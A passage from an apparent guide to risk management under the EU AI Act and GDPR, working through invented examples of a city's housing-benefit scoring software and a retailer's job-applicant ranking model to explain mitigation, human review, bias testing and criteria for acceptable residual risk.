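Article 9(5) of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists three kinds of measure for providers of high-risk systems. It does not expressly call the list a ranking, but the second kind applies only to risks that the provider cannot eliminate, so design has to come first. The danger that the city's assistant reveals a stranger's letter can illustrate all three:

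1. **Remove or reduce the risk by design.** The supplier trains the language model without the city's letters, so the model cannot have memorised them. It also restricts the assistant's search to the file of the claimant in question.
2. **Control what remains.** Someone may have put a letter in the wrong file, so a filter blocks answers that contain names or addresses from outside the claim. It may still miss a nickname.
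3. **Inform and train.** The instructions warn caseworkers that the assistant may quote the wrong person's letter, and a short course shows them how to recognise and report this.

The order makes sense because a design change applies to every claim without relying on caseworkers to read a warning, believe it and have time to act on it. The provider must reduce risk through design as far as is "technically feasible", so one that could restrict the search would not comply by issuing a warning instead. Article 9 does not bind the city as a deployer, but the city has the same reasons to prefer a restricted search.

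The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation version, contains similar examples for companies that collect training data from the internet. They can exclude certain websites and categories of data before collection. Afterwards, they can filter the data, pseudonymise them, replace some with synthetic data, or limit how much the model memorises. Excluding a patient forum is safer than filtering out diagnoses later, because no filter will recognise every diagnosis.

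### Controls that fail together

Two controls often protect people less than their separate test results suggest. Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 wrong scores and each catches 80%. The first misses 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 160 of those, leaving 40 errors, or 4%.

If the second reviewer catches only half of the errors the first missed, 100 errors (10%) remain. The city can't detect this problem from the second reviewer's record alone, because catching 700 of the 800 errors the first reviewer caught and 100 of the 200 the first missed still gives a catch rate of 80%. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, 200 remain and the second check catches no additional errors. The city has to test the two checks together to find out which case applies.

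Two reviewers tend to miss the same errors if they have had the same training and read the same incomplete file, or if the second sees the first one's decision. Two models trained on the same past claims can also miss the same errors. A second check is more useful if it uses different information, such as the claimant's answers in a phone call.

The same problem could cancel the gain from hiding the score. The estimate of 60 households assumes that appeals still correct 80% of the remaining wrongful refusals. But if the new screen mainly prevents obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to recognise. If appeals corrected only 70% of them, 90 households would lose their benefit (1,000 × 30% × 30%), as many as before.

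Sometimes one control works only if another does. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance programme, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Because both steps must succeed, they correct only 64% of the detectable errors. If two reviewers instead worked independently and each corrected 80% of those errors, together they would correct 96%.

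One control can also prevent another from being applied. In the simulation's combined approach, only unflagged cases can receive an ordinary review, so nobody catches a failed correction in a flagged case. Twenty-four jurisdictions reached their target when reviewers corrected 60% of the flagged errors, and 27 did when reviewers corrected all of them. A city that stops checking a claim once the software has flagged it would create the same gap.

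### Human review as a control

Both EU laws rely on human review. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether such oversight prevents discrimination. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some participants had no AI support, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

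The professionals followed the discriminatory ("generic") AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The researchers had warned them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so this is also evidence against trusting a warning, the last kind of measure in Article 9(5). The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people can overrule a fair recommendation to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

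Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases overall. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the advice half the time, so the overseers were not following it blindly. Worryingly, the professionals were no more sceptical of the AI that discriminated. The experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, so a real recruiter might behave differently.

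Reviewers can do much worse when the AI's advice is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately incorrect AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A team that knew only the higher figures would have greatly overestimated how many AI errors radiologists catch. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people chose equally across racial groups on their own, but followed a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time.

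Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice repaired a wrong judgement in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it cannot be compared directly with the radiologists' results. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the US public switched to wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and military cadets at 3.9%. The choice of reviewer seems to matter, though the experiment did not test whether people overlook errors that the AI fails to point out.

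Human review can also make a result fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured the gender balance of candidates on a scale where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters selected from them. Recruiters who searched without recommendations reached 0.813, so review closed much of the gap but not all of it.

The design of the task affects how well people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. A screen that lets a caseworker accept a score with one click but requires a written reason for overruling it therefore discourages the corrections the city relies on.

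Reviewers seem to make fewer errors when they have evidence they can check quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether creditors' court claims meet legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited the relevant passages reduced their errors by 62% on one requirement about the debt's balance and by 48% on the debtor's address. The city's software could similarly show reviewers the bank entry behind a low score.

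The city can also direct its reviewers to the most doubtful cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions with the strongest signs of bias identified 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection. For the city, 5% would be 1,000 claims a year. But 45% of the harmed candidates were outside that 5%, so the city would still need to check some of the other claims at random.

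Overruling the software more often does not always improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) mentions a study of 15 service companies in which managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations had worse average results. A caseworker who overruled every low score would catch all the wrong ones, but the software would then be useless. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidance on when to overrule, and feedback that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases.

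### Mitigations that create new risks

A measure against one harm can increase another. The supplier could protect past claimants by adding random noise while it trains the scoring model, so that no single old claim has much influence on the result. This limits what an outsider can learn about any one claimant, but it also makes general patterns in the claims harder for the model to learn. If the noise raised the rate of wrongly low scores from 5% to 6%, the city would have 200 more wrongly low scores a year. With the baseline controls, 18 more households would lose their benefit (200 × 45% × 20%). The added errors may fall mainly on small groups, because the model has few examples of their circumstances and the noise can hide what those examples have in common.

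Removing data can have a similar drawback. Gaudeul and colleagues made their banking model "fair" by removing gender and nationality, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. They had first tried a toolkit of bias-reduction methods but could not protect both characteristics well enough at once. The exact loss is uncertain because they had only 528 training examples and no separate test set.

Neither result rules out such a mitigation. The city should enter the new harm in its own row of the register, along with the people affected, so that the register doesn't show only the improvement. It should then compare both rows before deciding.

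### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The bias tests described earlier may require a record of who belongs to an ethnic minority. That record could harm those people if it leaked or if a caseworker used it in a decision. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have relaxed the AI Act's rules on such data, and the final amendment followed much of the data protection authorities' criticism.

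The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported extending the existing permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that undetected bias may be a wider danger than the additional processing. But the Commission had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others, and the two bodies wanted the strict standard kept in all cases. For systems that are not high-risk, they also wanted to limit the permission to cases where the possible effects of bias are serious enough to justify using sensitive data.

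The new Article 4a, inserted by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires strict necessity in every case. It omits the test of seriousness that the two bodies had requested. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, it instead limits the permission to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This part of the article permits bias checks but does not require them, although providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias. The two bodies had also asked for examples, and a recital now mentions tools that assess applications for public permits or licences.

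The article sets six conditions, three of which were described earlier (no adequate alternative data, no access for other parties, and deletion). Under the other three, the organisation must limit re-use of the data and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation; control and document who has access; and record why the sensitive data were strictly necessary.

Two of these conditions may complicate the city's work. If the city measures the software's error rate for each ethnic group, it apparently cannot let the supplier see the underlying records, though it could share group-level results that identify nobody. The city must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, so if the supplier later retrains the model, the city may have to collect such data again and show again that this is strictly necessary.

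### Checking a mitigation and rating the risk again

A mitigation may achieve less than the city expects, so the city should write down beforehand which number the mitigation is supposed to change. Hiding the score, for example, should lower the share of wrong scores that lead to a refusal from 45% to 30%.

The city could mix 200 closed claims with known wrong scores into the caseworkers' normal work without affecting the claimants. If caseworkers overrule 120 of the scores, they still refuse 40% of the claims, and the true rate could plausibly be between 33% and 47%. The middle estimate of the residual risk would then be 80 households rather than 60. The test should also include claims with correct scores, to show whether caseworkers have started to overrule every score.

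*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see an AI prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence. It suggests measuring how often reviewers correct errors, how long they take and how serious the remaining errors are, and checking whether reviewers trust the system more for some groups than for others, which an average would hide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, starts by describing the task and its risks. In its hiring example, the AI may judge applicants less suitable than they are, which gives reviewers a specific error to look for.

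When the team rates the risk again, it should change only what the measure affects. Hiding the score makes a wrongful refusal less likely, but no less harmful to a family that loses its benefit. An emergency payment would not change the number of wrongful refusals, but it could prevent an eviction. Whether the city may accept the remaining risk is a separate decision.

Each mitigation also needs an owner. The EDPB's template asks for a responsible team, but a named person is better, provided that person has the authority to act. For example, the head of appeals can reassign staff when decisions take too long, whereas a data protection officer can only advise doing so. The register should show the owner, the control's status, the latest evidence and the date of the next check.

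### What reopens the analysis

The EDPB's template lists two kinds of change that can call for a new DPIA of existing high-risk processing: a change in the processing itself, and a change in its organisational or societal context. Neither the template nor the AI Act specifies how large a change has to be, so the city should decide in advance what will reopen its analysis:

| Event | Why the old rating may no longer hold | What to repeat |
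|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or replaces a model | Overall accuracy may stay the same while errors move to another group | Error tests for each group, and tests for leaks of training data |
| The city uses the scores for a new purpose, such as choosing whom to investigate for fraud | The possible harm and the people affected change | The whole analysis, including necessity and proportionality |
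| Errors become more frequent because of drift | The likelihood estimate rests on old claims | Error tests, and the calculation from wrong scores to lost benefits |
| An incident or near miss occurs | A control failed, or the team overlooked a threat | The rating of every risk that depends on the same control |
| A control weakens, for example because the appeals desk loses staff | The rating counted on that control | Every rating that includes it |
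| Evictions become faster or more common | The same wrong score now does more damage | Severity, and the time limit for appeals |

The trigger for drift can be a number. Suppose the city checks a random sample of 400 claims every quarter and expects 20 wrongly low scores, or 5%. It could reopen the analysis if it finds 30 or more. If the true rate is still 5%, chance alone will produce that many in only about one sample in 50. If the rate has risen to 8%, about two in three samples will contain at least 30. The city could miss the increase in one quarter, but would probably notice it in the next. A lower trigger would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

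The city's contract should require the supplier to announce new versions of either model early enough for the city to repeat its tests before installation.

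## Deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the trial with closed claims turned out as described, so the city expects 80 households a year to wrongly go without housing benefit even with all its mitigations in place. It now has to decide whether it may use the software. Three separate tests bear on this decision, and a team that merges them can overlook a failure on one because of a good result on another.

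### Necessity, proportionality and acceptability

Processing is necessary only if it works and no less intrusive means would achieve the same purpose. The EDPB expects evidence on both points, such as the alternatives the controller considered and how effective they were. Software meant to find errors in claims therefore fails the necessity test if it doesn't find them, even if no alternative does either.

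Processing is proportionate if its benefits justify the interference with people's rights. The controller assesses proportionality only if the processing is necessary, and weighs the benefits to the people concerned, to itself and to the public.

Acceptability asks whether the residual risk is within the limit the organisation set in advance. Suppose the city accepts nothing above "medium" on the EDPS grid and lets nothing expose a person to violence. Three parts of its project could then fare like this:

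| Part of the project | Necessity | Proportionality | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software uses ten years of well-protected bank records, though three months' records would give equally accurate scores | Fails | Not reached | Passes |
| Water meter readings are the only way to find undeclared partners, but the city has to question 900 households to find 12 | Passes | Probably fails | Passes |
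| The assistant shortens the wait for every claimant by a week, but could reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The water meters pass the last test because 900 of 20,000 claims is a "low" likelihood on the city's scale, which gives a "medium" rating if the questioning counts as limited harm. That rating leaves out what the city gains. The checks look hard to justify when the city weighs 12 discoveries against 888 cases of pointless questioning about who sleeps in a flat. The assistant's benefits, by contrast, are large and the danger is remote, but the city has ruled out that kind of harm, so it has to block the assistant's access to protected addresses first.

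The benefits of a system should not lower its risk rating. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in a 2014 statement, WP218, that the controller's legitimate interest is irrelevant to assessing the risks and belongs in the balancing test (Falque-Pierrotin, 2014). A director who calls a risk "medium" because the software saves €2 million a year is using a benefit to rate the risk instead of weighing it against the risk.

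The EDPB template can cause another mistake because it covers proportionality in Section 3, before errors and attacks in Section 4. A city that fills in the form once, in order, would judge proportionality without counting a possible leak of the bank records, so it should reassess proportionality when it knows the residual risk.

Controllers have not always had to strike this balance so explicitly. According to *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, the data-protection authorities' 2017 guidelines on DPIAs did not expressly call for an assessment of whether the operation as a whole was proportionate, although the Belgian authority did. Article 9 of the AI Act still contains only the test of acceptability, so the supplier can satisfy it with software that the city, as controller, cannot lawfully use.

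### What the criterion has to cover

Article 9(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, even if they are already below the provider's own limit. Suppose the supplier tolerates wrong scores for 5% of claims and has reached 4%. If better training data would lower the rate to 2%, the supplier can't stop at 4%. If the rate is still 9% after the supplier has done everything feasible, it must not sell the software for that purpose.

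The draft standard prEN 18228 leaves the judgement to the provider, who must set objective criteria but receives no levels. The contents list of the CEN-CENELEC draft shows what those criteria have to cover:

- a management policy for establishing them (clause 4.2.2)
- general requirements for the criteria (4.4.1)
- a process for setting and updating the criteria for individual residual risks (4.4.2)
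- a separate process for the overall residual risk (4.4.3)
- the evaluations that use them: of the risks found in the analysis (7), of each residual risk (9.3) and of the whole (10)
- variation in the protection of fundamental rights, and criteria for interferences with those rights (Annexes C.2 and C.3)
- objective evidence for the criteria (Annex D)

The separate process for the overall risk matters because small risks add up. If the city allows each risk to seriously harm up to 100 households a year, and it has five risks that each seriously harm 80, every risk in its register is within the limit, but together they could harm up to 400 households. Some households may be affected by several risks, so the total could be lower, but those households would bear more harm.

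"Objective" can hardly mean free of value judgements, but the provider can set a criterion that two people would apply in the same way. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, obtained for example by measurement or test. An audit can establish that 70 households wrongly went without benefit last year, but deciding whether that number is tolerable takes a value judgement.

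Acceptable risk is hardest to define for fundamental rights. Both annexes that deal with the criteria are "informative", which in a standard means they give guidance but set no requirements. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on the forum of the EU-funded standardisation project StandICT.eu, Prinzie observed that there are many methods for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. She gave the example of a system that wrongly rejects a student and may infringe the right to education, a harm that the system's benefits typically cannot offset. She asked readers to suggest methods, but the only reply recommended interdisciplinary work and wider consultation without naming a method.

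Prinzie's point about benefits needs a qualification. EU law permits many interferences with rights if they are necessary and proportionate, and a court considers the benefits when deciding whether an interference was justified. But benefits can't offset an unjustified interference, so a provider can't set the quicker admission of 1,000 students against the unlawful rejection of one.

The draft also has the provider take account of the "state of the art", which it describes as what people generally accept as good practice in technology. This is a sensible guide for electrical faults but can mislead when rights are at risk. If every supplier's software misjudged people with irregular incomes, the error would be common practice but might still be unlawful discrimination.

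### The argument that rights cannot be handled as risks

Some critics think the whole exercise is misconceived. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, called the approach risky for fundamental rights in EDRi's *Risk-based approach to data protection* (2014), while the GDPR was still under negotiation. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, explain the philosophical objection, which can be set out in four steps:

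1. A fundamental right marks a moral boundary. Anyone who crosses it without justification commits a serious wrong, even if the victim suffers no tangible harm.
2. Every person holds the right in full. The city owes a claimant the same respect for it whether the chance of a breach is 30% or 0.3%.
3. A risk rating discounts a harm by its likelihood, and an acceptability criterion then allows the organisation to leave the lowest-rated harms alone.
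4. The city would therefore treat an unlikely breach as if it owed the claimant less, which contradicts the second step.

Yeung and Bygrave accept that violations differ in scale and in how blameworthy they are. Reading five years of diaries, for example, is a larger violation than reading one private letter. But they argue that these differences do not mean that anyone can rank violations from trivial to serious and dismiss those at the bottom.

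The usual reply accepts the first two steps and rejects the conclusion. According to WP218, rights must be "just as strong" when the processing is relatively low-risk, and only the effort needed to comply varies with the risk. Both the florist and the city have to answer a customer or claimant who asks for a copy of their data. The florist can look in an order book, while the city needs a procedure, trained staff and a reliable check that it is not sending bank records to an impostor. *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), a white paper from the think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership, and Gellert's *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk* (2017) take the same position.

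Quelle (2017), in *The ‘Risk Revolution’ in EU Data Protection Law*, considers this reply too easy. She argues that if the law makes controllers adjust their measures to the risk, it also changes what they are obliged to do. In her view, this conflicts directly with the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, whose provisions do not scale with risk. The 2018 version of her chapter gives the example of a commuter who requests her travel data from a train operator only so that her employer will refund the fares. The operator must answer the request even though hardly any risk is involved.

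Quelle seems right about duties whose content depends on risk. Article 32 requires "appropriate" security, so a person whose data the controller considers harmless is legally entitled to weaker protection than a patient is. The reply that only the effort differs describes this from the controller's side. That reply works better for rights such as access, because the controller may not scale them to the risk.

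Yeung and Bygrave offer a way to reconcile the two ideas. Processing that would clearly violate a fundamental right is unlawful, whatever its risk rating. Their example is a smart home assistant that records all the occupants' conversations to target advertising at them. Risk assessment is for borderline cases, where a violation is uncertain. In those cases, the more probable and severe the violation, the stricter the safeguards must be.

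This applies well to the home assistant but less well to the housing software. A wrongful refusal clearly wrongs the family, and the uncertainty is about which 80 of 20,000 claimants will be wrongly refused. A housing office that was allowed no mistakes would have to close, with or without software. The objection is still useful here because it limits what "acceptable" can mean. The city may accept a system that makes some mistakes, but it may not treat any particular mistake as acceptable. Each of the 80 families keeps its full claim to a correction and to the money. The objection would therefore defeat any criterion that did not provide for finding and compensating those families.

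### Who should judge

Article 9(5) does not say who judges whether a remaining risk is acceptable, and earlier drafts would have answered more of the question. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared those drafts during the negotiations. The Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase it took from medical device law. It left out that law's explanation that providers need not reduce a risk so far that the balance of benefit and risk gets worse.

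The history of medical device regulation made Fraser and Bello y Villarino sceptical. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and a revised version ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. One piece of advice to manufacturers was to put the economic analysis in a separate document. The two scholars concluded that a rule nobody can follow to the letter encourages companies to hide their trade-offs.

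They preferred the Parliament's draft, under which the risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. In negligence cases, courts judge reasonableness by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. The scholars wanted this weighing to favour safety, and suggested the British test, which excuses omitting a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose another appeals officer would cost the city €60,000 a year and spare 20 households the loss of €7,200 each. The officer would cost less than the €144,000 those households would lose, so the city could not refuse the precaution under the British test, or even under one that gave safety no extra weight.

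The final Act adopted the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably" and the involvement of stakeholders from this paragraph. The dispute over who should judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable has therefore moved to the standards and to practice, and each possible judge has a weakness.

Providers know their systems best, but they also pay for the precautions, which gives them a reason to accept more risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take, to keep up with OpenAI.

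Standards bodies are more detached from any single product than providers are. But the same scholars doubt their legitimacy, because industry insiders dominate them, they have little experience with human rights, and civil society groups often lack the money and status to take part. The committee that wrote prEN 18228 has a group working on inclusiveness and surveyed its participants in 2025, and 146 of 195 eligible people responded, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee avoided a political decision by not setting levels of acceptable risk, but this leaves the decision to providers, whose interest in low costs was the original worry.

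Regulators have a better claim to speak for the public, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino want them to issue detailed guidance. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, written after the Act was final, also calls for more guidance and further legal acts. But regulators are not elected either. Yeung and Bygrave report that many data protection authorities are short of staff and face complaints about slow and inconsistent advice.

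The people affected know what a harm means in their lives, but they rarely agree with each other. Claimants who get their money a week sooner may tolerate an error rate that those wrongly refused would not. ETUC reports that a guide which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published with the Danish Institute for Human Rights in December 2025 includes affected people, their representatives and experts on rights in the discussion of likelihood and severity. The deployer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

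Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes the Act as a compromise that departed from a broader approach centred on whether society finds AI acceptable. This leaves the question of social acceptability open, and no risk criterion can answer it. Residents may object to a machine scoring poor people at all, even if it makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers.

A city is better placed than most companies to deal with this because it has an elected council. The council can adopt the criterion in public after hearing from claimants, and the head of housing can then apply it. A private company has no equivalent, but it can at least keep the decision away from whoever is responsible for selling the product.

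### Very severe harm that is unlikely

The EDPB adds one substantive rule in a footnote to its explainer. A risk "may be deemed non-acceptable" if its potential severity is very high, even when its likelihood is low. The word "may" leaves the controller a choice. The EDPS grid is stricter, because an organisation whose limit is "medium" can never accept a risk in the grid's most severe column.

An absolute ban on systems whose failure could kill someone would go too far for some uses. Software that helps dispatch ambulances can contribute to a death, but so can a dispatcher working without it, and a hospital region that rejected every such system might lose more patients. It is more useful to compare the risk of using a system with the risk of not using it.

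There are nevertheless good reasons to give likelihood less weight when the harm is extreme. Nobody can compensate the dead or make a disclosed address secret again. Estimates of rare events are also unreliable. If the city accepts a risk to someone's life because the harm is "very unlikely", that estimate may come from a test too small to find the problem.

### The four decisions

The four outcomes in Section 6 of the EDPB template correspond to different results of the tests.

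The controller can **abandon** the processing. The EDPB's grounds for doing so include unacceptable risks, failure of a required test, and advice from the data protection officer, the people affected or the authority. A city that can't show why it needs ten years of bank records has to give up that version of the project, although it may propose another that uses three months of records.

It can **consult** the authority, and must do so where the residual risk is high, even if it finds that risk acceptable. For example, the council might accept a high risk of delayed payments because the alternative is worse, but the city would still have to consult the authority before it started. Consultation doesn't make up for a failed necessity test.

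It can **proceed** as planned if the processing has passed every test and the controls behind the ratings will be working when it starts.

It can also proceed **on conditions**, which it must list and meet before the processing begins. Launching in March and opening the appeals desk in September would not qualify, because claimants would spend six months without a safeguard already counted in the rating.

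The template makes explaining the decision optional. The city should explain it anyway, because Article 24 of the GDPR requires the city to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a ticked box is very little evidence of that.

### A criterion written out

The city's criterion might read as follows. The figures are invented, and another council could defend different ones.

1. The city will not use the software until it has met every legal duty on its list and the software has passed the tests of necessity and proportionality. A low risk rating cannot make up for a failure.
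2. The best estimate of households that wrongly go without benefit may not exceed 70 a year, the number an audit found in the last year before the software. If the high estimate exceeds 140, the city may only run a pilot on up to 2,000 claims, in which a second caseworker checks every refusal.
3. In no group that the city tests may the rate of wrongly low scores be more than three percentage points above the rate for all claimants.
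4. The city will not accept any known way in which the software could expose a person to violence, however unlikely it is.
5. Serious harm from all risks together may affect no more than 100 households a year, counting each household once.
6. If the city can't estimate a likelihood, it treats the risk as above the limit.
7. Every household that the city finds to have been wrongly refused receives the full amount owed, and the city covers its rent if it faces eviction while an appeal is pending.
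8. The city will consult the data protection authority about any high residual risk, even one within these limits.
9. The council adopts these rules before anyone rates the risks, after hearing claimants and their advisers. Only the council may relax them, and it must publish its reasons.

The limit of 70 is based on the idea that claimants should not fare worse than before. This criterion is easy to explain and check, but if the housing office was careless last year, it allows the same carelessness to continue. It would also allow the software to shift all the errors onto one group, which the third rule is meant to prevent.

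With an estimate of 80 households, the software fails the second rule. It also fails the third, because the test found wrongly low scores for 15% of claimants with irregular incomes, compared with 5% overall. The city could respond by leaving the claims of people with irregular incomes, about 2,000 a year, entirely to caseworkers. In the other 360 test claims, 14 scores (3.9%) were wrongly low. At that rate, the remaining 18,000 claims would include about 700 wrongly low scores, and 56 households would go without benefit (700 × 40% × 20%). At last year's error rate, caseworkers would wrongly refuse about 7 of the 2,000 households they handle, for a total of 63.

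That is within the limit of 70 if claims with irregular incomes are no harder for caseworkers than other claims, which the city should check. The high estimate is still about 160 for the software alone, mainly because the test was small and nobody knows exactly how many refusals the appeals desk will correct in time. If the project meets the other rules, the city can proceed on the condition that it removes claims with irregular incomes from the software, opens the appeals desk, and starts with 2,000 claims.

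## A full worked analysis: a model that ranks job applicants

The following case and its figures are invented to show how the steps fit together. A private furniture retailer receives 12,000 applications a year for jobs in its shops, warehouses and delivery vans. Its recruiters read all of them, find 1,800 applicants qualified and hire 600. The retailer wants to buy a model that scores every application, forwards the best 3,000 to the recruiters and recommends rejecting the other 9,000. The retailer keeps applications for five years, so its archive holds 60,000.

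### Who owes which assessment

The supplier, as the provider, will have to run the risk management process in Article 9 of the AI Act from 2 December 2027. The retailer, as the deployer and controller, needs a DPIA before it starts using the model, because the model evaluates people systematically and its scores largely determine who gets an interview. The retailer doesn't need a FRIA. Generally, only a public employer or a private provider of public services would need one for this model.

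If the supplier sells the model before December 2027, Article 9 may not apply to it until its design changes significantly. The retailer's contract therefore requires the supplier to disclose error rates for women and men and to allow a trial on the retailer's own files.

### Purpose and boundary

The purpose is to find the qualified applicants in less time. Recruiters spend about six minutes on each application, or 1,200 hours a year. If they read only the 3,000 applications that the model forwards, they need 300 hours.

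The retailer first tries a less intrusive alternative, adding three yes-or-no questions about shifts, work permits and driving licences to the application form. These would have removed only 1,500 of last year's 12,000 applications, so the retailer can still argue for the model.

The system boundary runs from the application form to the rejection letter and includes the archive. The team excludes the supplier's training of the model and records this in the DPIA, but still examines the errors that training causes. It also excludes the interviews, provided interviewers never see the scores.

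### Limits set before the ratings

The directors adopt four limits before anyone rates a risk:

1. The project must meet every legal duty on the retailer's list and be necessary and proportionate.
2. No residual risk may be above "medium" on the EDPS grid, read with the same likelihood bands as in the housing office. An unknown likelihood counts as too high.
3. The share of qualified women whom the process drops may be at most two percentage points above the share of qualified men, and vice versa.
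4. The process may drop at most 150 qualified applicants a year.

Without the limit of 150, the retailer could close the gap between women and men by making the model worse for men.

### Assets and existing controls

| Asset | Why it matters to applicants | Existing control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of 60,000 applications | It holds CVs, addresses and scans of driving licences | Login with a password and a code | Implemented |
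| Scoring model | An error can cost someone an interview | Supplier's test of overall accuracy | Implemented, but without results by sex |
| List of proposed rejections | Nobody may read the applications on it | Recruiters can overrule the model | Planned |
| Recruiters | They decide who is qualified | Training on equal treatment | Partially implemented, as half have attended |
| Stored scores | A manager could look up a colleague's score | None | None |

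Because the recruiters' power to overrule the model exists only on paper, the team gives it no credit in the baseline ratings.

The team then reviews the life cycle and interviews a dozen recent applicants and the staff representatives. One applicant asks whether her future manager could see her score, a possibility nobody on the team had considered. After removing duplicates, the team enters five risks in the register.

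### Unequal error rates

The supplier runs the model on last year's 12,000 applications, which the recruiters had already judged. Of the 1,000 qualified men, the model would have dropped 120, or 12%. Of the 800 qualified women, it would have dropped 144, or 18%. At the men's rate, it would have dropped 96 women, which is 48 fewer. Because these figures come from a sample, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points, or about 21 to 75 women.

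The retailer hires only a third of its qualified applicants, so the 48 women lose about 16 jobs between them. Other qualified applicants get those jobs, so the error hardly hurts the business, which is one reason the retailer might never notice it.

For a qualified woman, the likelihood of being dropped because of the difference is 48 in 800, or 6%, which is "low". The team rates the severity as "limited" because she loses a one-in-three chance at one employer and can apply elsewhere. On the grid, that combination is "medium". The original model is within the directors' second limit but exceeds their limits on the gap (six points, with a maximum of two) and the total (264 people, with a maximum of 150).

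The supplier traces much of the gap between women and men to one feature, the number of months since an applicant's last job. This feature is a proxy for sex, meaning it partly stands in for it. Women have more often taken time out of work to care for children, and the model penalises that time. Without this feature, the model drops 14% of the qualified women, and the figure for qualified men stays at 12%.

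The retailer also wants recruiters to read the 1,500 applications that the model rejected by the smallest margin. In a trial with 20 wrongly rejected men and 20 wrongly rejected women, recruiters recovered 10 of each through this review.

| Process | Qualified men dropped | Qualified women dropped | Women lost to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 120 (12%) | 144 (18%) | 48 |
| Proxy removed | 120 (12%) | 112 (14%) | 16 |
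| Review of borderline rejections only | 60 (6%) | 72 (9%) | 24 |
| Both measures | 60 (6%) | 56 (7%) | 8 |

With both measures, the process would drop 56 women. At the men's rate it would drop 48, so the excess is 8. The gap falls to one percentage point and the total to 116 people, both within the limits. The rating on the grid remains "medium" because 8 in 800 is exactly 1%, which is still in the "low" band that starts at 1%.

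A small average gap can hide a larger one in a subgroup. Suppose the model drops 30 of the 100 qualified women over 55 and 82 of the other 700. The drop rate for all 800 women is 14%, but it is 30% for the older women and 12% for the rest. *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) describes a research project that covers such "intersectional" discrimination, which affects people because of a combination of characteristics. The retailer should also test combinations of age and sex, although the groups quickly become too small for a firm result.

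### A breach of stored applications

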